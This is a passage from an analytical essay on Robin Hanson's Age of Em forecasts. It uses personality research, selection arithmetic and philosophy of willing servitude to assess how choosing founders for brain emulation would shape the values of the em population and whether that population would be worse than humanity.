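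Hanson expects ems to find their lives worth living, because productive people tend to be happier. Alexander grants that this is hard to dispute on utilitarian grounds, where only the balance of happiness and suffering counts. But he points out that the people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* are also safe and well fed. He wants to defend his own values even if they are "provincial and arbitrary".

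Hanson thinks Alexander undervalues work. He says most of the people we admire today are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in ems who resemble them. This is a fair answer for ems whose employers haven't altered them. A surgeon who loves surgery cares about her patients and takes pride in her skill. But if an employer controlled her reward centres, she could be just as content doing any other task, and the comparison with workaholics would no longer support Hanson's case.

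## What is known about the traits and values of productive people

Hanson, Caplan and Shulman all make claims about people alive today. If the best lawyers and programmers already tend to be devout, obedient or unconcerned about their own survival, employers who copied them for their skill would spread those attitudes too. Studies of living workers can measure how strong these tendencies are.

Most of these studies measure personality traits, which describe how a person usually behaves and feels. Values are what a person considers important, such as pleasure, tradition or equality. Conscientious people plan ahead and finish what they start, but they may have very different values from one another. The forecasts are largely about values, so findings that link traits to output are relevant only if those traits also correlate with particular values.

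### Traits that go with good performance

Psychologists usually sort personality into five main traits: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *A century of research on conscientiousness at work* (Wilmot and Ones, 2019) combined 92 meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many studies) covering more than 1.1 million people and 175 work-related variables. Conscientiousness had an average correlation of 0.20 with these variables.

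*Big five personality traits and performance* (Zell and Lesick, 2021) looked at performance alone, using 54 meta-analyses with 554,778 participants. Conscientiousness again had the strongest correlation, at 0.19, followed by openness (0.13), neuroticism (−0.12), extraversion (0.10) and agreeableness (0.10).

The signs of these correlations agree with Hanson's list of traits, but the correlations are weak. Conscientiousness correlates with performance at only 0.19, so differences in it account for less than 4% of the variation in performance. Many outstanding workers must therefore be no more conscientious than their colleagues.

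The true figure may be lower still, because journals are more likely to publish strong results. In *The Validity of Conscientiousness Is Overestimated in the Prediction of Job Performance*, Kepes and McDaniel (2015) reanalysed the largest collection of such data in research on hiring and concluded that earlier researchers had overestimated the correlation by about 0.06. But in *Mapping Domains of Life Success*, Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones (2025) checked 111 meta-analyses of personality and success, and all 42 that included a test for this bias reported little or none. Since most of the 111 did not include a test, a range of roughly 0.14 to 0.20 seems fair.

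Wilmot and Ones also found that conscientiousness predicts performance less strongly in highly complex occupations. They found that conscientious people do best with conventional goals that take persistence, and prefer predictable surroundings. In a later comparison of nine occupational groups, *Occupational characteristics moderate personality–performance relations in major occupational groups*, conscientiousness predicted performance in every group, while the results for the other traits differed considerably.

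Intelligence shows the opposite pattern and predicts performance best in complex jobs. Hanson expects most em jobs to be complex, so these findings support his forecast of very clever ems more than his forecast of very conscientious ones.

The data give less support to Caplan's prediction of docile servants. Hanson found that docile people tend to be more agreeable, more neurotic and less open. Agreeableness goes with slightly better performance, but higher neuroticism and lower openness go with worse performance. If docility correlated at 0.3 with agreeableness and neuroticism and at minus 0.3 with openness, and had no other link with performance, its correlation with performance would be about minus 0.05. Employers who selected only for performance would then end up with workers slightly less docile than average.

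*Life Success Reimagined* (Chevrier, 2025) describes a related result from Wilmot, Wiernik and Ones, who grouped kinds of success by the personality profiles that go with them. High performance, accomplishment and leadership fell into one broad group, while deference fell into another with stability and balance. Wilmot remarked that leaders have to "ruffle feathers" to stand out. An employer could still find a deferential person who performs superbly, but would have to look for both qualities.

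### Why agreeable people earn less

Hanson often uses successful people as a guide to ems, and success usually includes high pay. *The Big Five Personality Traits and Earnings* (Alderotti, Rapallini and Traverso, 2022) combines 896 estimates from 63 articles. It measures the association between each trait and earnings after controlling for other influences, which in many studies included education or occupation. The average association was +0.025 for conscientiousness and −0.035 for agreeableness.

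These figures are much smaller than those for performance, partly because the researchers removed some of the ways personality affects pay. A conscientious child, for instance, may earn more later because she did well at school. The negative sign for agreeableness is more informative. About 42% of their main estimates showed a statistically significant loss of earnings for agreeable people, and only about 5% showed a gain.

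Agreeable people seem to perform a little better and earn a little less. Alderotti and colleagues suggest that agreeable people may go into caring work, which tends to pay badly. They may also bargain less hard. Neither explanation would give an employer a reason to avoid copying agreeable people. An employer gains from a worker who produces more than her pay suggests, and once copying had pushed wages close to the cost of hardware, skill at bargaining would affect pay much less.

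Early employers might still choose founders by reputation and income, which are easier to see than output. Investors who scanned the highest earners would end up with slightly less agreeable people than investors who tested candidates on the job. Alderotti and colleagues also found that the earnings penalty for agreeableness was larger in Australia, Britain and the United States than elsewhere, so the first founders' home countries could matter.

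### From traits to values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz sorts values into ten basic kinds: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. Benevolence means care for people close to oneself, and universalism means concern for everyone and for nature. He arranges the ten kinds in a circle. People who care a lot about one value usually care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite it.

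Psychologists have pooled 60 studies that measured both these values and the five traits. The strongest link was between agreeableness and benevolence, with a correlation of 0.61, followed by openness and self-direction at 0.52. The other 48 correlations were all below 0.5, and neuroticism had no clear link with any value.

Conscientiousness is the best predictor of performance among the five traits, but it predicts values only weakly. Its correlations were 0.37 with security, 0.27 with conformity and 0.17 with achievement, a modest tilt towards the orderly, rule-abiding population that Hanson expects. But openness is also associated with good performance, and open people care less about tradition, conformity and security, and more about novelty and independence.

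### How far selection could move the average

Like the earlier calculation about religiosity, this one is an illustration, not an estimate of what would happen. Suppose employers copy the 1,000 most productive of 8 billion people, who average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. Their average on a trait that correlates at 0.2 with productivity would then be 5.3 times 0.2, or about 1.1, standard deviations above the population mean.

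The founders vary in the trait almost as much as everybody else, with about 96% of the original variance. Selection this severe leaves hardly any variation in productivity, but at a correlation of 0.2, most of the variation in the trait is unrelated to productivity.

Suppose a value correlates at 0.3 with that trait and has no other link with productivity. Its correlation with productivity is then 0.2 times 0.3, or 0.06, and the founders' average shifts by only about 0.3 standard deviations. About 63% of founders would hold the value more strongly than the average human, compared with 50% without selection.

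The same method works with the measured correlations. Conscientious people care more about security, which contributes 0.19 × 0.37, or 0.07. Open people care less about it, which contributes 0.13 × −0.24, or −0.03. The total is 0.04, and multiplying by 5.3 gives a shift of about 0.2. The table gives the shifts for all ten values, calculated from the links that were at least moderate in the pooled studies.

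| Value | Traits that link it to performance | Shift in the founders' average (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | Openness and extraversion | +0.4 |
| Universalism | Openness and agreeableness | +0.4 |
| Self-direction | Openness | +0.4 |
| Achievement | Conscientiousness and extraversion | +0.3 |
| Benevolence | Agreeableness | +0.3 |
| Conformity | Conscientiousness and agreeableness, partly offset by openness | +0.2 |
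| Security | Conscientiousness, partly offset by openness | +0.2 |
| Hedonism | Extraversion | +0.1 |
| Power | Extraversion, outweighed by agreeableness | −0.1 |
| Tradition | Agreeableness, outweighed by openness | −0.1 |

The figures are rough because the method treats the five traits as unrelated and leaves out weaker links, which could change a figure by a tenth or two. Researchers also usually measure how much a person cares about one value compared with the others, so all ten values can't rise together, and some of the increases must be too large.

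Still, the table doesn't suggest that the population would be conservative, as Hanson expects. The founders would be slightly keener on novelty and independence than most people, and slightly less attached to tradition. If ems became conservative, it would more likely be because of poverty or a more direct link between values and output. The table also doesn't support the fear that selecting among people would remove love of pleasure or care for others. Bostrom's and Alexander's bleaker outcomes would require altered minds or much stronger selection pressure than these correlations provide.

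If investors chose founders by income, benevolence would fall by about 0.1 instead of rising by 0.3, based on Alderotti and colleagues' figure for agreeableness. A preference for self-promoting people could do more harm if it favoured those high in the Dark Triad traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). *Dark Triad traits are associated with self-enhancement and openness-to-change values* (Hedrih, 2026) reports on a meta-analysis in which people high in these traits cared more about their own status and less about other people's welfare.

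### Religion and long hours

Hanson's argument that selection would make ems religious depends on religious people being more productive. The best test would compare the output of believers and unbelievers in the same jobs. The personality data offer an indirect test, because Schwartz counts religious devotion as part of tradition. In this test, the correlation between tradition and performance is about minus 0.02, and 46% of the founders would be more attached to tradition than the average human. That is close enough to half that chance, or a small direct effect of religion on work habits, could reverse the result.

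The evidence on devotion to work is also indirect. *Same Involvement, Different Reasons* links conscientiousness both to workaholism, where people feel driven to work, and to engagement, where they enjoy it. Employers who selected conscientious people would probably get more of both. Conscientiousness therefore doesn't indicate whether ems would enjoy their long hours, as Hanson's do, or only feel compelled to work them, as Caplan's might.

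A long working week also doesn't show that somebody produces more per hour. Firms today value people who will work 70 hours partly because two people working 35 hours each need twice the training and have to keep each other informed. An employer of ems could run a second copy that already had the training. Stamina would then matter little, except in long projects that depend on memory of recent work.

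### Where the arithmetic could fail

The calculation assumes that productivity and the traits follow bell curves, that the correlations hold among the very best workers, and that employers choose founders for productivity alone.

Output in some occupations doesn't follow a bell curve. A few novelists sell millions of books, while most sell hardly any. This may not matter much, because the calculation depends on people's ranks and the best 1,000 are the same people however large their lead, but it does matter if luck produces the long tail. A novelist whose first book happened to become fashionable may be no more talented than thousands of others, so selecting her would move the average of any trait connected with talent less than if talent explained her sales.

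The second assumption is harder to check. Only one person in 8 million belongs to the top 1,000, so a random sample of 1.1 million people would probably not include any of them. Researchers have measured the correlations among ordinary employees and have to assume that the relationship stays linear at much higher levels of productivity. If conscientiousness stopped rising once productivity reached three standard deviations above the mean, a correlation of 0.2 would produce a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations rather than 1.1.

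The line could also get steeper at the top. Perhaps only someone obsessed with her work can become the best in the world at it, even though mild obsession makes little difference to an ordinary employee. The founders would then be stranger than the calculation suggests, and Caplan's picture of workaholics without much personal life would be more plausible.

Employers might also measure productivity badly. Many studies of performance rely on supervisors' ratings, and supervisors may rate friendly employees higher than their work deserves, which could explain some of the apparent advantage of agreeable people. Any advantage for early or famous founders would also make the shifts smaller.

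Choosing the best person separately for each occupation would change the size of the shifts only slightly. The most productive person among 8 billion would be about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.2 between a trait and productivity would give a shift of about 1.3 standard deviations in that trait. But the traits that help would vary between occupations, and so would the values that come with them.

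### What elites value

Experiments with elite students allow a more direct comparison of values. *Economic Inequality*, from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, describes one by Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits. They tested 208 Yale Law School students in 2007, 2010 and 2013 and compared them with other groups of Americans. Each subject divided real money between herself and an anonymous person, and the researchers varied how much it cost to give.

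Suppose that each dollar a person gives up delivers only ten cents to someone else. A person who cares about equality may still give up a lot so that the other isn't left with almost nothing. A person who cares about efficiency, meaning the total that both receive, will keep the money, but will give more away when each dollar given up delivers more than a dollar. By varying how much each dollar delivered, the researchers could separate concern for equality from plain selfishness.

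According to Boston University, the Yale students favoured efficiency over equality by four to one. Berkeley undergraduates favoured it by about three to two, and American adults split about evenly. The Yale Daily News article *Are the elite fundamentally different from other Americans* reports that the result also held for people with graduate degrees who earned more than $100,000 a year. Markovits called this "an eliteness effect". The Yale students were also more selfish than the general public.

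MindBlog's *The wealthy are different from you and me* (2015) quotes the study's finding that the students who were more equality-minded in the laboratory were also more likely to take jobs at nonprofit organisations. Investors who looked for founders in the best-paid firms would therefore be choosing from a group that had already lost some of the students who cared most about equality.

In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?*, Preuss, Reyes and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment with a different elite, business students at an Ivy League university, and found similar results. These students left earnings substantially more unequal than the average American did, whether the inequality came from luck or from merit. They also responded about ten times as strongly as the average American when redistribution reduced total earnings.

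These gaps are larger than the shifts in the table. If people's preferences lie on a bell curve, the average has to move by about 0.8 standard deviations for the share favouring efficiency to rise from 50% to 80%. The direction also differs, because Schwartz counts equality as part of universalism, which the table predicts would rise among productive people. So either elites learn their attitudes to equality, or these attitudes are connected with ability or ambition in a way that the five traits don't capture.

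There is good evidence that productive people learn some of their values. *Exposure to Ideology and Distributional Preferences* (Fisman, Kariv and Markovits, 2009) found that first-year students at Yale Law School put more emphasis on efficiency if their instructors stressed traditional economic ideas than if their instructors drew on the humanities. The school assigns these students to instructors at random, so selection can't explain the difference. A company that scanned students before law school would probably get emulations with somewhat different attitudes from those of students scanned afterwards.

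A writer on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy objected that behaviour in an economic game doesn't reveal political views. The investor George Soros, for example, tries to make as much money as he can in the market and still favours redistribution by government. The objection is sound for forecasts of how ems would vote, but weaker for forecasts of how they would divide money and jobs among themselves, because the games are more like that than like voting.

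The experiments give some support to Hanson's prediction that ems would care less about sharing, but the cause would be selection, whereas he relied mainly on poverty. They support Shulman's argument only partly. Someone who cares about the total and not about who receives it might more easily accept that a better copy should take her place. But Shulman's copies also have to give up everything they have, and the Yale students were less willing than the public to give up even a few dollars.

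### Weak correlations and hard requirements

In all of this, employers select for output, and they select for values only indirectly, through their correlation with output. Shulman instead expects employers to gain so much from deleting copies that they would hire only people who accept deletion, which selects for a value directly. Refusing to copy anyone disobedient would do the same. Direct selection is far more powerful than selection through a weak correlation.

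Suppose one person in a thousand would accept deletion, and the attitude behind this willingness had a correlation of 0.2 with productivity. If employers ignored this willingness, about 2% of the 1,000 most productive people would accept deletion. If employers required it, all of their founders would accept deletion.

The requirement would also leave much less variety in acceptance of deletion. If this attitude follows a bell curve, the most accepting 0.1% of people average 3.4 standard deviations above the mean and have only about 7% of the original variance. A value that correlated at 0.3 with the attitude would shift by about 1.0 standard deviation, three times as far as in the earlier illustration. For example, if acceptance of deletion went with strong loyalty to groups, the founders would be much more loyal than most people even if loyalty added nothing to their output.

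A requirement has a large effect even when many people meet it. If a quarter of all people would accept deletion, that quarter would average 1.3 standard deviations above the population mean in the underlying attitude. Selection for productivity would shift a trait that has a 0.2 correlation with productivity by less than that, even if employers took only one person in 8 million.

Someone could accept deletion out of devotion or because of a view about identity, so the founders' beliefs might still be quite varied, unless one of these reasons was much more common among people who met the requirement.

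Requirements also make the best available founders less productive, because fewer people qualify. Suppose founders must accept a fatal scan, being copied, being deleted and following an owner's orders. If one person in ten would accept each of these, independently of the others and of ability, only 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify. The best thousand of them would average 3.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, compared with 5.3 for the best thousand overall. If each standard deviation is worth a fifth of average output, as in the earlier examples, the qualifying thousand would produce about 19% less than the best thousand overall.

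Employers would accept this loss only if they gained more from the requirements. Shulman's threefold gain from deletion would easily exceed it. Saving 9% by not paying wages would not make up for it, so employers would probably require obedience only where coercion raised output or the law required ems to obey. A founder must also accept a fatal scan if no other kind exists, however much talent this excludes. The data on living workers therefore don't settle Caplan's or Shulman's forecasts, because both depend much more on what employers would insist on than on what good workers are already like.

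### Why copies may differ from today's workers

Employers value conscientiousness today partly because they can't watch everyone or rely on them to turn up in good condition. Wilmot told the University of Toronto that the trait predicts an absence of counterproductive behaviour particularly well. An em's employer could avoid many of these problems by starting each copy from a well-tested state. Even a disorganised genius who does superb work one morning a month might then become one of the most valuable workers in the economy.

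If spurs did most of the work, selection for persistence and self-control could be weaker than the studies suggest, and selection for peak ability could be stronger. Managers, and anyone else whose work depended on months of memory, would still need to be reliable. Openness seems to go with good performance, and conscientiousness would matter less, so a population of spurs might be even less conventional than the table implies.

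Careers also shape people. *Openness to Experience as a Predictor and Outcome of Upward Job Changes* treats openness as both a cause and a result of moving into managerial and professional work. If so, scanning open people before their careers began would capture only part of the openness found among successful professionals. But Alderotti and colleagues found that measuring personality before earnings made no clear difference to the results, except for agreeableness. This suggests that most of the link between personality and pay doesn't come from success changing people.

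The links between traits and values might also weaken under the conditions Hanson describes. In the 60 pooled studies, the links were similar in individualistic and collectivist countries. But *Motivational Basis of Personality Traits* (2014) combined data on 9,935 people in 14 countries and found that most of these links were weaker where people faced greater financial, environmental and social threats. Ems who could lose their hardware along with their jobs would face a severe threat of this kind, so their personalities might be even weaker evidence of their values.

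## Whether the selected population would represent humanity, and whether it would be worse

Even if researchers could predict the average em's values exactly, they wouldn't know whether the em population resembled humanity, because a population can have an ordinary average and be very unusual in other ways. They also wouldn't know whether a difference made the population worse. Arguments about ems often confuse these two questions. People who dislike the forecasts point out how odd ems would be, as if that made their world bad, while those who like the forecasts treat the ems' happiness as proof that nothing had been lost.

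### Average, range and proportions

An em population matches humanity's average if, for example, the average em cares about tradition as much as the average human does. It matches humanity's range if every outlook found among humans is also found among ems. It matches humanity's proportions if each outlook is as common among ems as among humans.

A billion copies of one exactly average person would match humanity's average but have almost no range. A population with a clan for every human outlook would have the full range, but its proportions would be badly wrong if half of all ems were copies of one person.

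Selection for productivity mainly shifts the average of a trait. The earlier calculation suggests that founders would keep about 96% of the usual variance in traits only weakly linked to productivity, although a reader of Overcoming Bias expected "a drastic restriction in the range of personality types". Unless employers insist on particular attitudes, most of the lost range would come from having so few founders, and most of the distortion in proportions would come from the unequal size of their clans.

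The answer also depends on which humans one compares ems with. Hanson points out that almost all humans before the last few hundred years lived on near-subsistence wages, as a billion people still do (quoted in Caplan, Econlib, 2016). If poverty gave ems farmer values, they might be more like most people who have ever lived than like today's Swedes or Canadians. The calculations below compare ems with the people alive when scanning begins, because employers would choose founders from that group.

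### How many founders it takes to keep a rare view

Suppose 1% of people hold some view, and employers choose founders without regard to it. Each founder has a 99% chance of not holding the view, so the chance that none of n founders holds it is 0.99ⁿ. That chance is 90% with 10 founders, 37% with 100, and 0.004% with 1,000. The table gives the chance that a view is missing.

| Share of humans who hold the view | 10 founders | 100 founders | 1,000 founders |
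|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | Almost zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A thousand founders would therefore include nearly every view that is at all common. But a people of eight million makes up only 0.1% of humanity and would have a 37% chance of contributing no founder. A religion with 800,000 followers would probably be missing.

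Even a group that did get a founder would be represented by only one person's version of its beliefs. A single Quaker founder, for example, would not reflect the disagreements among Quakers.

These figures overestimate the representation of any view that employers select against. If a church with a hundred million members taught that a fatal scan is suicide, and its members obeyed, none of them would be founders, however many people the laboratories scanned.

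Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of Hanson's book, refers to the "variation in values and productivity needed to run the em economy". An economy may need much less variety than humanity has. It needs people who like detailed work and people who like persuading others, but it can probably do without most of the world's minor religions and political philosophies.

### How unequal clans distort the proportions

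A large number of founders doesn't guarantee a balanced population, because some clans might be much larger than others. The effective number of founders accounts for this. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each clan's share of the population. With 1,000 equal clans, it is 1,000.

Suppose that one clan holds 30% of all copies and the other 999 share the rest equally. The large clan's squared share is 0.09, and the others together add only about 0.0005. Dividing 1 by the sum, 0.0905, gives about 11, so this population with 1,000 founders would be about as concentrated as one with 11 equally large clans.

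If half of humanity holds some view, the share of ems who hold it would typically differ from 50% by 50 percentage points divided by the square root of the effective number. With 1,000 equal clans, the typical difference is 1.6 points. With an effective number of 11, it is about 15 points. In this example the difference would almost always be close to 15 points, because about 65% of ems hold the view if the large clan does, and about 35% if it doesn't.

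The effective number is a poor measure of the range of views. A view held by 1% of humans would almost certainly survive in at least one of the 999 smaller clans. About 0.7% of ems would usually hold it, but there is a 1% chance that the large clan would hold it, which would raise its share to about 31%. Making more copies wouldn't correct these accidents of sampling, because a clan that grows from a million members to a billion still descends from one person.

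The calculation assumes that all members of a clan agree, but copies with different experiences would sometimes change their minds. If 80% of each clan's copies kept the founder's view on a question and 20% switched, the typical error would fall from 15 points to about 9.

A 30% clan is also close to the largest that Hanson thought likely, and he was thinking of clans that dominate an occupation. A clan with 30% of the lawyers might be a tiny part of the whole population, but it could still have a large effect if the occupation were influential. If one person's copies held 30% of all judgeships, her opinions about punishment would matter a great deal, even if society's overall mix of opinions looked normal.

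### Hanson's moral evaluation

Hanson presents himself as an expert on what would happen, not on how good it would be. But in his chapter summaries he says that the em world does well by utilitarian criteria, because so many creatures in it would find their lives worth living, and that being an em would seem good to most ems.

He thinks it also does well by the standard most people use. In the book's chapter *Choices*, he cites a 2013 study in which people evaluated possible societies of the year 2050. They cared little about future wealth, pleasure, freedom, crime or disease. They cared somewhat more about self-discipline, equality and respect for tradition, and most of all about whether future people would be honest, warm and caring.

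Hanson suspects that people answer this way partly to make a good impression, since praising kindness shows respect for the usual norms. If he is right, the answers are weak evidence about what makes a future good. It is also uncertain whether ems would be warm, since that depends partly on whether employers chose founders by output or by income.

On Econlib (2016), Caplan asked Hanson to rate three situations from 0 (hell) to 10 (paradise): Earth as it is, the Age of Em as the book describes it, and an Age of Em that ends in human extinction within a year. Hanson took the first to mean a future in which nobody ever develops ems or any other AI, and gave it a 2. He gave the em future a 5 and the version in which humans soon die out a 4.9.

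Caplan was appalled and replied on Econlib that human extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that no number of ems could make up for it. Hanson answered that if the future as a whole has enormous value, a tenth of a point is an enormous harm.

The ratings are weaker evidence about em lives than they seem. Hanson gave the em future a 5 because reaching that stage would give civilisation a decent chance of continuing, so much of the gap between 2 and 5 could come from what follows the ems. Someone could agree with all three ratings and still think the em era itself would be dreary.

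Hanson's other argument is about how to judge descendants. *Superintelligence 18*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, quotes him comparing critics of the em world to parents who might disown a son for refusing to fight for his country or taking a job with a cigarette manufacturer. Hanson says the parents should first ask whether patriotism or opposition to smoking is really one of their core values, or just an opinion they adopted in support of a deeper value. Foragers criticised farmers and farmers criticised industry, so people today should expect to dislike what comes next. He asks readers to find out what ems would enjoy, what they would be proud of and how they would criticise us. If readers still want to disown ems after that, he can't confidently say those readers are wrong.

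This advice helps correct mistakes about em life. A reader who imagines exhausted, frightened workers may learn that Hanson expects them to be rested and proud of their skill. But the ems' approval can't settle whether their world is good, because competition would favor copying people who suit its conditions. Caplan's docile servants might think their own world equally good.

The comparison with parents also fits only in part, because a disowned son already exists and suffers from the rejection. People who object to the em world before anyone has built it object to creating certain people in large numbers, which is more like deciding what children to have.

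### What a narrower population might lose or gain

In October 2016, a reviewer of Hanson's book called the em world "an efficiency utopia" and complained that ems live to work and that Hanson treats democracy as inefficient. Alexander similarly objects to the loss of leisure. Both are complaints about losing particular things, and they would apply even if humans came to live the same way.

The loss of variety is a separate objection. Some people value variety in character and belief for its own sake, just as they would regret the loss of a language even if its last speakers had happily switched to English. Others value it for its effects, since a population with few kinds of people would probably try fewer ways of living and have fewer members who object when the majority is wrong.

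Copying also makes it more dangerous to misjudge a person. Suppose 2% of humans would abuse public office, and no test can identify them. If officials come from thousands of equally small clans, about 2% of them will be abusers, and the other 98% can watch for them. If a single clan fills 30% of the posts, there is a 2% chance that nearly a third of all officials are abusers. The expected number of abusers is the same in both cases, but a government that can handle a few at a time might not survive so many at once.

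However, a population that doesn't represent humanity could be better than one that does. If employers never copied the cruellest tenth of humanity, ems would differ from humans in average, range and proportions, and most people would call this an improvement. A population that kept its promises more often than people do now could also be better. Anyone who objects to lost variety therefore has to say which varieties are worth keeping.

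It would be hard to remove only the bad traits. Agreeable people tend to be kinder, but they also tend to conform more, so an employer who selected against cruelty might also select against dissent. A trait can also be admirable in one person and dangerous in a million copies, as with the loyalty of Shulman's soldiers. And because employers would select for profit, they would reduce cruelty only where it cost them money, and a little cruelty might make a debt collector more profitable.

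### Whether contentment is evidence of a good life

Hanson's utilitarian case depends on ems finding their lives good. Philosophers and economists have long been wary of such judgments from people who have had to adjust to bad conditions. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Preferences that change to fit what a person can get are called adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen made the related point that very poor people may learn to take pleasure in small comforts, so their satisfaction can hide how much they lack.

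This worry applies most directly to ems whose attitudes have adapted to their conditions. An em who loved travel but stopped caring about it once she couldn't afford it is in the fox's position. But a founder who already loved 70-hour weeks as a rich human, when she was free to do other things, didn't lower her standards to fit her circumstances. When her copies say they enjoy working, that is less suspect than when many poor workers say it today.

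Still, she formed that preference under human conditions. She may have liked working long hours when she was a famous lawyer with high pay, admiring colleagues and the freedom to resign. This is also a problem for Hanson's argument that ems would be happy because productive people are happier. If part of their happiness comes from money and status, copying them until their wages fell to near subsistence would remove part of what made them happy.

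Even if every em's contentment were real, selection would create another difficulty, because that contentment would be good evidence about the ems' own lives but no evidence about whether their jobs would suit most people. Suppose only 1% of humans would enjoy a certain job. Out of ten billion people, employers could still choose from a hundred million who would, and if they copied only these people, every worker would be content. The workers would be just as content if 90% of humans would enjoy the job.

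Employers might also select people who only say they enjoy the work. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 candidates enjoy it and say so, and that a fifth of the other 900 say the same because they know employers stop copying people who complain. Then 280 candidates claim to enjoy the work, but only 100 of them, or 36%, do. Employers would have a financial reason to identify these 100 only if real enjoyment improved the work, and inspecting the emulated brains directly might help them do so.

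Ems' actions would be better evidence of their welfare than their words, but selection affects actions too. Hanson expects that ems would usually have a right to suicide. A low suicide rate would still be weak evidence that their lives are worth living, because a clan whose members often ended their lives would be a poor investment, and employers would stop copying it. Suicides would eventually be rare whether conditions were good or only bearable to the ems who remained. The wish to have more copies of oneself is even weaker evidence, because competition selects for it directly.

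Emulation would allow tests that provide information a survey of working ems could not. Researchers could start two copies of one person from the same saved state, give them different working hours, and offer both a comfortable retirement with no penalty for leaving. To learn about people in general, they could do the same with volunteers who don't resemble the successful founders. In either test, researchers would need to decently treat any copies who hated the experience.

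### Willing servants, chosen or made

Some philosophers would object to a population of contented servants even if the tests showed that they were all happy. Most of the recent argument concerns designed AI. Steve Petersen, who defends creating AI servants, compares them to an employee who has decided after some thought that he likes washing dishes and wants to do it for a living. Petersen sees no reason why a designer shouldn't make an AI that would reach the same conclusion in the same way.

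Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, reply that if AI deserves as much moral consideration as humans, its designers should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore other values. They particularly worry that people will be tempted to create servants who cheerfully sacrifice themselves. They think the comparison with a human dishwasher leaves out his childhood, when he could try out different values and reject those of his parents.

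In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues, without relying on history, that a person who lives only for others fails to recognise her own worth. One of his examples is a being with human-like intelligence and feelings that happily destroys itself to test the temperature of a can of soda. He contrasts such servants with a real colleague who has cleaned a university cafeteria since the 1980s and enjoys it. An employee like that takes orders, but he chose the job because it suits him, and he can leave.

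In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) considers the form of AI servitude that is easiest to defend. His imaginary AI servants enjoy serving, never have to do anything immoral, and could leave at any time. They had no earlier desires to overwrite, but they also want nothing unrelated to their service. Bales argues that creating them would still impair their autonomy.

His first reason is that every goal the servants have comes from another person's wishes. They vacuum, for example, because someone else wants a clean room. He compares them to a wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She wears what her husband likes, invites the guests he prefers, and is content.

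The second concern is where the desires come from. In an example by Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth is less industrious until a dean has her hypnotised into working just like Ann. The two women now have similar characters, but most people would say that only Ann governs her own life. Bales thinks something similar is wrong with a mind whose creator chose its desires for convenience.

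One objection is that the servants have lost nothing, because otherwise they would never have existed. Bales answers that an act can be wrong without making anybody worse off. His most relevant example, from Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child in order to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than not live at all.

A person chosen for liking service differs from a mind that someone made to like it. A human founder would have friends, tastes and opinions, and Bales accepts that even the most servile human keeps many independent desires. She would also have acquired her liking for service in the ordinary way, as Ann acquired her diligence. On both points, the case against copying her is weaker than the case against building Bales's AI servants.

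Three features of the em economy would narrow this difference. One is that a copy may be a new person rather than the founder continuing her life. If she is the founder, the founder's childhood is her own history. If she is a new person, somebody created her already liking service because that was profitable, which comes close to what Bales condemns. Philosophers who disagree about whether people survive uploading may therefore also disagree about whether em servants are free.

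The age of the founders matters too. If companies scanned children and trained the resulting ems for work, those ems would have had much less chance than the dishwasher to explore and reject values.

Employers could also reset copies. On Mele's account, a desire that someone implants in a new being is suspect if the being cannot in practice get rid of it. A founder might tire of service after ten years, but if her employer resets her copies every week, none of them will reach that point.

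### How much a founder's consent covers

Most founders would presumably agree to being copied. In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman (2024) reviews a long tradition of arguing that the law should allow servitude if people genuinely consent to it. The opposing tradition holds that some rights are inalienable, meaning a person can't give them up even if she wants to.

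Frederick, in *Voluntary Slavery*, takes a position between these. He argues that people have to discover by trial and error what kind of life will fulfil them, and that some may be right to guess they would be happiest obeying someone else. He would allow them to do so, but he rejects lifelong contracts because people can be wrong about themselves.

His limit would rule out a contract that bound an em for several subjective centuries. Its implications for a spur are less clear. A spur that agrees to work for one hour and then end has made a contract for life, but it has very little time to discover a mistake. If the spur is only a brief part of a longer life, as Hanson expects ems to believe, the agreement covers just an hour of that life.

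Consent to copying would mean least when it came from founders who cared least about their copies. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* noted that egoists who don't identify with their copies might agree to copying with hardly any assurances about how employers would treat them. Such a founder would think she was signing away somebody else's future, but each copy would remember agreeing and have to live with the result. Hanson relies on this memory to make ems accept their place, but these copies would also remember not caring what happened to the copies.

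### Which judgments depend on facts

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, while others would remain however much anyone learned about ems.

| Judgment | Facts that matter | Ethical questions that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Ems' values differ from humanity's | Who the founders are and how large their clans grow | Almost none, once people agree which humans to compare them with |
| Ems have good lives | Whether they are conscious, and how they feel when complaining is safe | Whether enjoying one's life is enough to make it good |
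| A narrow population is worse | Whether it makes more mistakes, or larger ones | Whether variety has value of its own |
| Copying willing servants is wrong | How they came to like service, and whether they can change their minds | Whether autonomy and self-respect matter apart from happiness |

Ethical theory could matter far more than any likely finding about how ems feel. Suppose ten billion humans each have a life worth 10 on some scale of well-being, and a trillion ems each have a life worth 1. The em world would have ten times the total well-being but a tenth of the average, so someone who cares about the total would prefer it, while someone who cares about the average would prefer the human world. Someone who thinks that a millionth, nearly identical copy adds almost nothing to the first might count the trillion ems as little more than a thousand lives.

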